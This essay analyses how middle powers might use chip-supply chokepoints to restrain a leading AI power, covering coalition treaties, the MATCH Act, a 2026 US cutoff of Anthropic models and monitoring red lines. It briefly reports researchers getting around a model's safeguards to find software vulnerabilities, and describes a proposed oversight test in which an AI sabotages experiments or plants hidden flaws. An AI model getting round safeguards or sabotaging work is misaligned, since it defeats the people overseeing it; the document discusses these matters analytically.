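The two plans complement each other, and the Conjecture and ControlAI group names MIRI's articles as rules that members of its proposed coalition could adopt. MIRI's Scher and colleagues explain in detail what a halt would involve but admit that the political will for it does not exist, and the coalition treaty is meant to create that will from outside.

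Middle powers would have reasons to be cautious about the MIRI version. It would prevent an AI hegemon, but it would let Washington and Beijing jointly decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow, perhaps to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands and Taiwan. Such states could ask for a seat in return for their cooperation, provided they did so before the superpowers settled the terms.

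### Free-riding, unequal costs and side deals

A world without a hegemon would benefit every middle power, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so each has a reason to leave the costs to others. Suppose that Canada's membership would raise the coalition's chance of success by one percentage point, and that American retaliation would cost Canada a tenth of a year's national income. Canada would gain from joining only if it valued freedom from domination at more than ten years of its income. Australia, which sells far less to the United States, might lose only a hundredth of a year's income. If its membership improved the coalition's chances by the same amount, it would need to value that freedom at more than one year of its income.

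A government could easily value prevention at ten years' income if it expected superintelligence to kill its citizens or end its independence, but not if it merely feared losing access to good models. Whether governments free-ride therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be. Subsidies for members can reduce free-riding, but probably not by enough to make up for doubt about the danger.

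MIRI describes similar problems in its own agreement. Monitoring would be expensive for small states relative to the size of their economies. Companies in non-member countries could undercut those in member countries, researchers might move to non-member countries, and members might hide projects there. MIRI proposes sharing costs, giving members access to the coalition's computing power, and denying outsiders chips and customers. The United States and China have the resources to do this, but a coalition without them would have much less computing power to share.

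A coalition could compensate the suppliers for their direct losses. ASML and TSMC together took in about $160 billion in 2025, which is about 0.4 percent of the annual income of a coalition with a third of world GDP. But money couldn't replace American protection, and losing that would matter far more to Taiwan than losing sales.

Washington would not need to defeat the whole coalition if it could win over a few members with separate offers. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* observes that Washington has more leverage when it negotiates with states individually than when it negotiates with a united bloc. It would probably make its best offers to the countries whose cooperation mattered most. If five chip-supplying governments each independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing such an offer, the chance that all five refused would be about 59 percent.

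An embargo on chips might survive some defections, though. Nobody can make leading chips for long without EUV machines, so if the Dutch kept withholding them, an agreement between Washington and Seoul would not secure American chip supplies indefinitely. But the Netherlands would then bear nearly all of the retaliation that the treaty was supposed to spread among its members. Closing markets to American AI is more fragile than an embargo, because each country that leaves the treaty becomes a customer again.

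### Leicht's criticism and the authors' replies

Leicht is the sharpest critic of the coalition treaty, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much pressure it would take to stop a superpower, but thinks what they admit shows that the plan is not feasible. He argues that the plan has no "off-ramps" (points at which a government could step back without losing everything), that countries would gain a lot by defecting, and that it is impossible to sell to countries with such different politics.

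Leicht also doubts that foreign rules can still shape American AI. Such rules work best when few people are paying attention, as when European technocrats wrote privacy laws that companies later applied worldwide. AI is now a prominent issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign attempts to control American companies. He thinks a campaign to use middle powers against Washington would offend Americans and discredit AI safety in the middle powers, where leaders have little to spare for a global mission. He would rather AI safety advocates helped governments defend themselves against the misuse of AI, protect their economies and avoid wars over AI.

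Leicht is persuasive about the present, since no government has proposed anything like the treaty, and any that did would struggle to explain to voters why they should suffer for a danger that many of them doubt. But he expects that the mood could change, and warns that middle powers might feel threatened enough to try to halt AI development through the chip supply chain, even though this would be "economically suicidal". If that is possible, a prepared plan with agreed steps might be less dangerous than an improvised embargo. The treaty would then need better ways to de-escalate, such as a fixed schedule for lifting each penalty once the leader complied.

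One of the treaty's authors answered two objections from a reader, who thought that the superpowers would accept huge losses if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away, and that Washington could pressure members one at a time. The author agreed that both problems were serious, but said that economic measures might still slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. The treaty could also add very heavy penalties for members that defected. The author thought that everything ultimately depended on conviction, because it would be difficult to tempt a government whose leaders believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence was the end of their state.

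That last reply is the strongest. Penalties for defection would discourage members from leaving, but they would also make governments less willing to sign, and Washington could offer to compensate any country that paid them. Conviction has neither drawback, but middle powers currently lack it.

ControlAI has made its case directly to Washington. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the group's founder, Miotti (2026), urges the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead an international prohibition. He reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. They make up fewer than one in ten members of the two parliaments, and none of them can commit a government.

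### What middle powers have agreed so far

Middle powers are cooperating more on AI than they were a year ago, mostly to depend less on American companies. Canada has been the most active. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, described a "rupture" in the international order at Davos in January 2026, and by September he was seeking a closer alliance with the EU (Bremmer, 2026, *Can Mark Carney build a new middle power alliance?*). Canada and Germany have an AI alliance, which the Canadian government showed off at a conference that month (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted the autumn's Canada–EU summit to produce a Middle Power Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Signatories would commit to defending their independence and cooperating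 on essential technologies.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* says Canada combines domestic capacity, narrow laws and coalitions on particular issues. The Quincy Institute describes a wider pattern, "workarounding", in which countries such as India, France, South Korea and the Emirates build overlapping networks in energy, data, defence and finance that give them more room to manoeuvre, though not full independence. Such networks could make a later embargo less painful for the countries that imposed it, but they don't oblige any country to impose one.

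Britain is trying to cooperate with other middle powers without offending Washington. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not weaken its "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain is well placed to coordinate work on testing and security, because its AI Security Institute examines frontier models and other governments have taken an interest in its work. It is less suited to leading a coalition against the United States, because it relies on the Americans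 for intelligence and to help maintain its nuclear missiles.

Opinions differ on how far this cooperation can go. An optimistic view published in Taipei Times (2026) is that the EU's economy, Canada's energy, Britain's financial markets and the resources of Brazil and Australia could together rival the influence of either superpower. There is some precedent for middle powers organising themselves. When the United States left a planned Pacific trade agreement in 2017, the other eleven countries went ahead without it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* cites the resulting pact as a recent example of middle-power influence. But the pact's members gained from trade with each other from the start and did not have to punish anyone.

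Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, wrote in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Colby has an obvious interest in discouraging them, but differences such as those between India and Japan over Russia suggest he has a point. The columnist Gideon Rachman is also doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), written in November, just after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

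Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now, and that governments should prepare to act together after an AI crisis. A crisis could give governments the conviction to form a coalition, but it would have to frighten those in Delhi and Tokyo as well as Brussels, and still leave them something to bargain with.

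## How the leading power can push back

Even a coalition with bargaining power would have to hold together while the leader tried to break it up. Washington could answer a threat with one of its own, or deter threats by making clear in advance that the consequences would be too severe for any country to risk. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of how. In June the United States cut foreigners off from the strongest American AI models, and by December Congress was about to vote on a bill that would let Washington decide where Dutch and Japanese companies may sell their chip-making machines.

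### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models stayed available.

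The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The US government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department fairly often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, but they normally concern particular customers, and a letter covering all foreigners had no precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic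 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that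 Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That limit did not last either, and OpenAI has since released stronger models to the public.

The allies were bystanders. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, cites a warning that the order could lock out Anthropic's staff in Canada and Britain. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best models. But none of these accounts mentions an allied government using, or threatening to use, leverage of its own in response, and Anthropic describes a settlement between itself, American officials and other American companies. Boekestijn's call to withhold ASML's machines came almost six months later, when he no longer held office.

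A lack of time probably explains much of this. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument works far too slowly for an 18-day cutoff, and Washington had made no demand that would trigger it. American customers had also lost the models, so the government had a strong domestic reason to end the ban soon. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what allies would do if a cutoff lasted a year.

The episode is better evidence of what the leading power can do. Washington needed only a letter to cut off access, and it took effect the same evening. The cutoff also hit Americans, but future ones may be more precise. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. Once AI companies can sort customers by nationality, Washington could cut off a single country, such as the Netherlands, without affecting others. Early access to unreleased models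 also gives U.S. officials a chance to object before a launch. A foreign government has less to complain about if it never had a model than if it has just lost one.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would apply to chipmaking machines that may never enter the United States. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in the Chinese factories that Washington has blacklisted, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Under the bill, Washington would close this gap itself if the Dutch and Japanese governments did not.

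A House committee's text from April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure. American officials would first list the machines that China cannot make well for itself and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Allies would then have until 240 days after the law took effect to do three things:

- control exports of the listed machines to the whole of China
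- refuse nearly all sales of equipment to the listed factories
- require a licence for any servicing there

Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the machines of any ally that had not complied. It could do this by claiming authority over machines with any amount of controlled American content, or by restricting the American parts that go into them. It could lift the controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them if the ally later relaxed its own. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), an advocacy paper from June, gives a shorter deadline of 150 days.

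This is well-designed compellence. It has a deadline, an automatic penalty for missing it, and a way out for an ally that complies. Middle powers drafting their own automatic embargo could copy much of it.

The bill also works mostly by denial. If The Hague refuses to restrict ASML, Washington restricts ASML itself, so refusing doesn't save any of the Chinese sales. Only the company could then defy the rules, and ChinaTalk lists the possible penalties as fines, seized assets and the loss of American technology. JP Morgan expects the act to cost ASML about 10 percent of its revenue in 2028. If losing American technology would cost it half, defiance would pay only if ASML thought the chance of that penalty was below 20 percent. One half is an assumed figure, and probably too low, because the light source of every EUV machine comes from San Diego.

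### How far the bill has got

Members of the House introduced the bill on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that its sponsors had already narrowed it, so that it still required licences for servicing but dropped a policy of refusing them. In July supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In August Semafor reported that the White House was opposed.

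Until November, Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the MATCH Act seemed unlikely to pass. New revelations about smuggled Nvidia chips then weakened the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been Washington's most influential voice for looser controls. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still gave the Dutch some hope, because Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year. But the negotiated defence bill released that night included the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. As of 9 December, both houses still had to vote on the defence bill.

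The Dutch have fought the bill hard, but only with words. Ministers had made two trips to Washington by late June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He was also preparing for the bill to pass. Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes as an unusual step. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced an appeal of his own. In December Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington, according to Darroch (2026) in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against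 Match Act*.

Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, called the bloc's export controls effective and said there was "no leakage". He also argued that allies should agree on restrictions with each other.

Dutch ministers promised to do everything in their power, but no Dutch official has publicly suggested withholding machines, spare parts or engineers from American factories. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing the trade publication Digitimes, mentions Dutch calls for protective measures at European level but does not name any specific measures. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* raises the possibility that ASML could redesign its machines without American technology. A redesign would free the company from this kind of pressure, but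 only long after the deadline.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument suits this dispute unusually well, because Washington would be threatening trade restrictions to change a Dutch decision on exports. The EU could respond before the 240 days ran out if it moved quickly, but the full procedure would take far too long. Governments with no chip toolmakers to protect would also have to vote for it.

Owning the world's most important chokepoint has so far not protected the Netherlands. The bill became milder and took eight months to reach a final text, but White House opposition may well have mattered more than Dutch lobbying. The stakes are low, since a tenth of one company's revenue is not worth a trade war, and the Dutch government might behave differently if it feared for the country's independence. It may also have made threats in private. But the bill directly targets ASML, and if the Dutch will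 not even hint at retaliation over it, Washington has little reason to expect them to retaliate over a training run.

The fight may move from Congress to the White House. Reiners points out that the president could decide how strictly to enforce the law, and that Trump wants good relations with Beijing. A quiet Dutch warning to the White House about servicing might achieve more than a public one to Congress.

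If the law takes full effect, the Dutch will lose some leverage over China, because ASML cannot threaten to withdraw engineers who have already left. They would keep their leverage over the United States, because the law would let Washington forbid sales to China but would not force ASML to keep supplying Intel.

### Tariffs and protection

Export controls reach only companies that use American technology, whereas tariffs can hit a country's whole economy. In July 2025 Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, to get tariffs of 15 percent instead of the 25 percent Trump had threatened. South Korea's pledge equals nearly a fifth of its annual national income, although the payments will take years. Both countries make products that American AI companies badly need, but neither openly threatened to withhold them.

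Their dependence on American protection helps explain why. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies face. One is abandonment, in which the partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when war comes. The other is entrapment, in which the partner drags its ally into a war over interests the ally does not share. Firm support for the partner makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, and keeping a distance does the reverse. The state that needs the alliance more usually fears abandonment more, and so has less bargaining power.

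AI gives allies new reasons to fear both being drawn into a war and being abandoned. If South Korea supplies an American AI project that China sees as a threat to its survival, it might help start a war in which South Korea would be an early target. If it refuses, it might lose the American protection it would need in that war.

| | What Washington provides | What makes a threat to withdraw it less believable |
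|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Arms, but no promise to fight | China might gain the factories that make American AI chips |
| South Korea | A defence treaty and about 28,500 troops | South Korea could build its own nuclear weapons |
| Japan | A defence treaty and about 55,000 troops | American forces need the Japanese bases to fight near Taiwan |
| European NATO members | A defence treaty, intelligence and most of the nuclear deterrent | Washington would lose bases, arms sales and influence over Europe |

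Taiwan has the most to fear from abandonment, since it has no defense treaty and its enemy claims its territory. It has little reason to fear entrapment, because a war between the superpowers over Taiwan would be its own war anyway. Japan and South Korea must worry about both. For the Netherlands, the danger of abandonment depends on Russia. European governments have been rearming partly because they no longer take American help for granted, and this may gradually make them freer to refuse American demands.

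An example with invented figures shows how much American protection can matter to an ally. Suppose South Korea's government believes that losing it would raise the chance of war from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, and that a war would cost five years' national income. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of national income a year. Even if the government saw only a one-in-five chance that the United States would withdraw its protection in response, threatening to cut off memory chips would carry an expected cost of 1.5 percent of national income a year, before counting lost sales or tariffs. A government might accept that loss to prevent permanent subjection, but not to get better terms on AI models.

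The United States can put pressure on a partner by suspending military aid and intelligence sharing, without withdrawing any soldiers. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents, it paused arms deliveries to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence. About a week later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the help resumed. This pressure would work more slowly on Japan or the Netherlands, because Ukraine was at war and depended on the help daily. But the United States can suspend help to one country at a time and reverse the decision within hours, so the threat is far more credible than a threat to leave NATO.

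Snyder's dilemma also changes if the leader succeeds. Washington could abandon even allies that had stayed loyal because they feared abandonment, once it no longer needed their chips or bases.

### Pax Silica and the rewards for staying close

Washington also offers rewards. The first signatories of Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition, included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. Qatar, the Emirates and India joined in early 2026, and the Netherlands in June. Members say they will coordinate their chip and AI supply chains and reduce their reliance on Chinese technology. They sign a political declaration, not a treaty, so a member could later join an embargo on the United States without breaking any law, but it would be leaving a group that includes most of the partners it would need.

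The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, three of the five governments that control the chip supply chain, now belong to Pax Silica. Taiwan took part in the founding summit as a guest. Pax Silica is useful to Washington even if it never produces a joint project, because officials who meet regularly with the Americans to plan supply chains are less likely to work on disrupting those chains.

The reward for joining Pax Silica is less certain. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped that signing would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Six months later the MATCH Act was in the defence bill. The White House runs Pax Silica and Congress writes the laws, so neither can promise an ally what the other will do. A middle power that gives up leverage in return for American goodwill has the same assurance problem as a leader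 does when middle powers promise to lift an embargo.

Access to models may become a more valuable reward. In June, the US government restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. If staggered access becomes routine, governments will compete for early access, and a country that has just threatened an embargo will not get it.

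### If China were the leader

Beijing would have different means against the same countries.

| | United States as leader | China as leader |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Can cut off hosted models the same day | Cannot recall open-weight models, but could stop releasing them |
| Export controls | American parts and software in chip-making tools | Rare earths, magnets and other materials |
| Trade | Tariffs | Import bans and limits on tourism |
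| Security | Can withdraw protection | Can threaten force, above all against Taiwan |
| Rewards | Models, chips and protection | Its market, reliable mineral supplies and cheap models |

China would find it hard to impose a cutoff like the one in June today, because so many of its best models are open-weight. But China gives its models away while it is behind, and if it took the lead, it might well guard its best ones as closely as American companies do.

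China's hold over materials is a more immediate danger. Reiners notes that the rare-earth controls of 2025 hit European companies as well as American ones, and expects that Beijing would punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. Capstone adds that a recent Chinese directive authorises countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them. The Dutch could therefore face Chinese retaliation if they obey the MATCH Act, or American penalties if they defy it.

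South Korea has faced similar pressure. After it agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the land. South Korea kept the system, but in 2017 it told Beijing that it had no plans to add more. China thus got a limited concession from a US treaty ally by hurting mainly private businesses, without ever announcing official sanctions.

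If China were the leading power, the alliance dilemma would mostly favour the middle powers. Beijing has no protection to withdraw from Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and Washington would want them to resist. Japan could cut off photoresist knowing that it had American military backing, which it would never have in a dispute with the United States. The middle powers would still fear entrapment, since Washington might push them into a harder confrontation than they wanted.

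That advantage would last only while American protection was effective. If China's lead became large enough for it to disable American forces, Taiwan, and then Japan and South Korea, would lose that protection even though the United States was still willing to help.

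## When to act: seeing the lead and using leverage before it fades

Middle powers' leverage over the United States may not last either. While the leader still needs foreign chips and machines, the danger looks too uncertain to justify an embargo. By the time the danger is obvious, the leader may have enough chips, or good enough AI, to do without its suppliers.

Suppose a government counts domination as a loss of 100 and an embargo as a loss of 2. The embargo is then worth imposing only if the chance of domination, multiplied by the chance that the embargo would prevent it, is above 2 percent. The figures in the table are invented.

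| | Chance that an embargo works | Chance of domination needed to justify it | Chance the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| In two years | 10 percent | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| In four years | 5 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent |

This government's fear grows sixfold, but it never acts because its leverage shrinks at the same time. To act, it would have to recognise the danger sooner or keep its leverage for longer.

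### What a middle power can see

Middle powers are well placed to count chips. Taiwan could require TSMC, and South Korea its memory makers, to report who buys what. Other governments can use public estimates, such as an Epoch AI tool that Stewart describes, which tracks chip imports by country. Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and the biggest sites use as much electricity as a city.

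Governments can also test any model they can get hold of. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, whose difficulty ranges from what a data analyst might manage to what needs ten years' experience. It also describes longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far in two American models, and international warnings followed. A middle power's own institute can therefore spot a dangerous ability, but only in models it can test. An order like the one in June could shut out British testers as well.

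The most important AI systems may never be released. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Of the 20 who had a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release.

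The researchers' reasons were mostly commercial. A company that sells its best research tool helps its competitors, and computing power that serves customers can't also speed up the company's own work. But companies also need revenue to satisfy investors. The sample was small, with only 182 people invited, but the argument about computing power is strong while chips are scarce. From outside, a data centre automating research looks much like one answering customers' questions.

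Even a perfect count of chips could mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. DeepSeek had not hidden its work, and had published a closely related model a month earlier. The officials were surprised mainly because they had not followed that work closely enough, which is discouraging for smaller intelligence services that follow AI even less closely.

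### Precise and ambiguous red lines

Automated AI research is the natural place for a red line because it could turn a small lead into a large one. But it will probably arrive gradually, in stages with no exact start dates. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI first to speed up human researchers, then to handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally to run the whole research cycle.

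Hendrycks and colleagues draw an ambiguous red line at an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Like the vague thresholds in the proposal for European deterrence, this may make the leader more cautious, but the leader may also cross the line by accident. Ambiguity means the threatening states don't have to impose an embargo over a technicality, but it also lets each member of a coalition claim that it isn't yet time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the red lines in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal as unclear and impossible to monitor.

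A precise line would be easier to write into an export law. For example, a coalition might demand that AI systems do no more than half of the research at any company. The company would have to decide what counts as half. AI might write nearly all of the code while people chose every experiment, or people might write the code for experiments that AI had chosen. The second arrangement could be more dangerous and still appear to comply better with the limit.

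| Red line | What outsiders would need to see a crossing | How the leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No bid for dominance through automated research | Evidence of intentions, from leaks or spies | Deny the intention |
| AI does no more than half of a company's research | The company's internal records | Change how it counts the work |
| No full research cycle without human approval | Inspectors or insiders | Have staff approve everything unread |
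| No refusal of agreed inspections | Only the inspectors' own reports | Hide a second site |

Better measurements would help, but most of them require the company's cooperation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a test in which an AI system sabotages experiments or plants hidden flaws, to measure how often the company's oversight catches it. They rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because it needs a realistic copy of the company's research environment. Dutch officials could not build that copy without the company's help.

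A red line at inspections suits middle powers better, because everyone can see when a government turns inspectors away. It also fits expert opinion fairly well, since almost all the researchers in the interviews favoured more transparency, though they disagreed about red lines. But the United States has not agreed to any such inspections, so middle powers would first have to compel it to accept them. A visible breach doesn't guarantee a response either. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

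A coalition could set both precise and vague red lines. A refused inspection, for example, could automatically trigger a mild penalty, such as a pause in upgrades for chip-making machines. The coalition could leave the trigger for a full embargo vaguer, since no government would want to start one by accident.

### False alarms and small steps

In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Washington sabotages the harmless project and invites retaliation.

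False alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones even if monitoring is good. Suppose that one suspicious project in 50 is dangerous, and that a government's monitoring flags 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 14 percent of its alarms would be correct. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also flagged a project, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to 57 percent. Middle powers that rely on American intelligence would struggle to find such a source, since the US government would be unlikely to supply evidence for an embargo against the United States.

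Waiting for more evidence may take too long, because a machine embargo works too slowly to help if the warning comes only six months before a breakthrough. A leader could also spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is. It might treat foreign spies as thieves, since the secrets that reveal a project's progress would also help a rival catch up. The Modern War Institute doubts that even great powers can count on recognising the last threshold before superintelligence.

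If the leader advances in small steps, it may never cause alarm. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate AI and will not get a clear warning, because their position worsens only slightly each month. As evidence, he cites the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. It put India in the second tier and divided the EU between tiers, yet top officials in the affected countries paid it little attention. Visits by the heads of AI companies have sometimes made matters worse, because European officials suspected a sales pitch.

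The June cut-off shocked middle powers more than Leicht expected, and several have since tried to depend less on American models. But that shock was about access, and if a company gradually handed its research over to AI, foreign governments would have no comparable event to react to. They might then wait to use the chip supply chain as leverage until they were desperate, as Leicht fears, when doing so would be more dangerous and less likely to work.

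### How fast chokepoints lose their value

American dependence on Taiwan is already shrinking. TSMC's first Arizona factory has made chips in volume since late 2024. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six chip factories and two packaging plants. It expected the site eventually to have about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity. Amkor, an American company, began building a $7 billion packaging plant nearby in October 2025 and planned to start production in 2028. Once it opens, fewer chips made in Arizona will have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

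The new factories do not weaken the Dutch position in the same way, because they all need EUV machines, and they may even strengthen it. An embargo on American factories today would leave TSMC free to supply American data centres from Taiwan. If much of that production moved to Arizona, the Netherlands could reduce it by suspending servicing there, without first persuading Taiwan to cooperate.

Rivals to ASML are at an early stage, and even a working prototype is far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Substrate, an American start-up, is developing lithography with X-rays and hoped to be producing chips by 2028.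 xLight, another American start-up, is working on a stronger light source with US government money, but it would go into ASML's machines rather than replace them.

Stockpiles could weaken an embargo sooner. Chinese chipmakers prepared for tighter controls by buying older lithography machines in bulk, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. American companies would find this harder today because chips and EUV machines are so scarce that a company that stored them would fall behind competitors that used theirs. If the shortage ended, stockpiling would become easier, and a public threat of an embargo would give companies a reason to start.

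AI could speed up the search for substitutes. Engineers already use it to design chips, and a more capable system might work out how to build better mirrors or steal ASML's designs. But the project could still move no faster than its slowest step. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, make a similar point about data centres. Electricity, water, chips and skilled staff take different amounts of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for power.

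Suppose that replacing ASML would take ten years, with four for research and design and six for building, testing and adjusting the machines. If AI made the research and design ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the replacement would still take 6.4 years. It would take 4.4 years if AI also made the physical work one and a half times faster, and one year if AI made everything ten times faster. The Dutch chokepoint is therefore likely to last until AI can speed up factories and supply chains as well as research. But a leader might gain a decisive advantage before then with the chips it already has, and the chokepoint would then no longer provide useful leverage.

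### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) looks at the same problem from the perspective of governments that might want to restrain AI later. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from its plan to limit training, inspect data centres and track chips. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the option to carry out such a plan and sorts them into four groups.

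| Group | What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They lose track of chips or of chip production, or developers evade monitoring | Difficult for lost chips and scattered production, possible for monitoring |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small sites, or need much less computing power | Difficult for scattered training, almost impossible for better algorithms |
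| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Societies depend on AI, companies gain influence, or states refuse inspections or enforcement | Difficult for dependence, otherwise mostly possible |

A chip embargo can achieve more before a model is trained than after. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it. The weights (trained parameters) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Once the leader has trained a model that can automate research, middle powers can no longer stop that research by withholding the chips for a large training run, and can only limit how many copies the leader runs.

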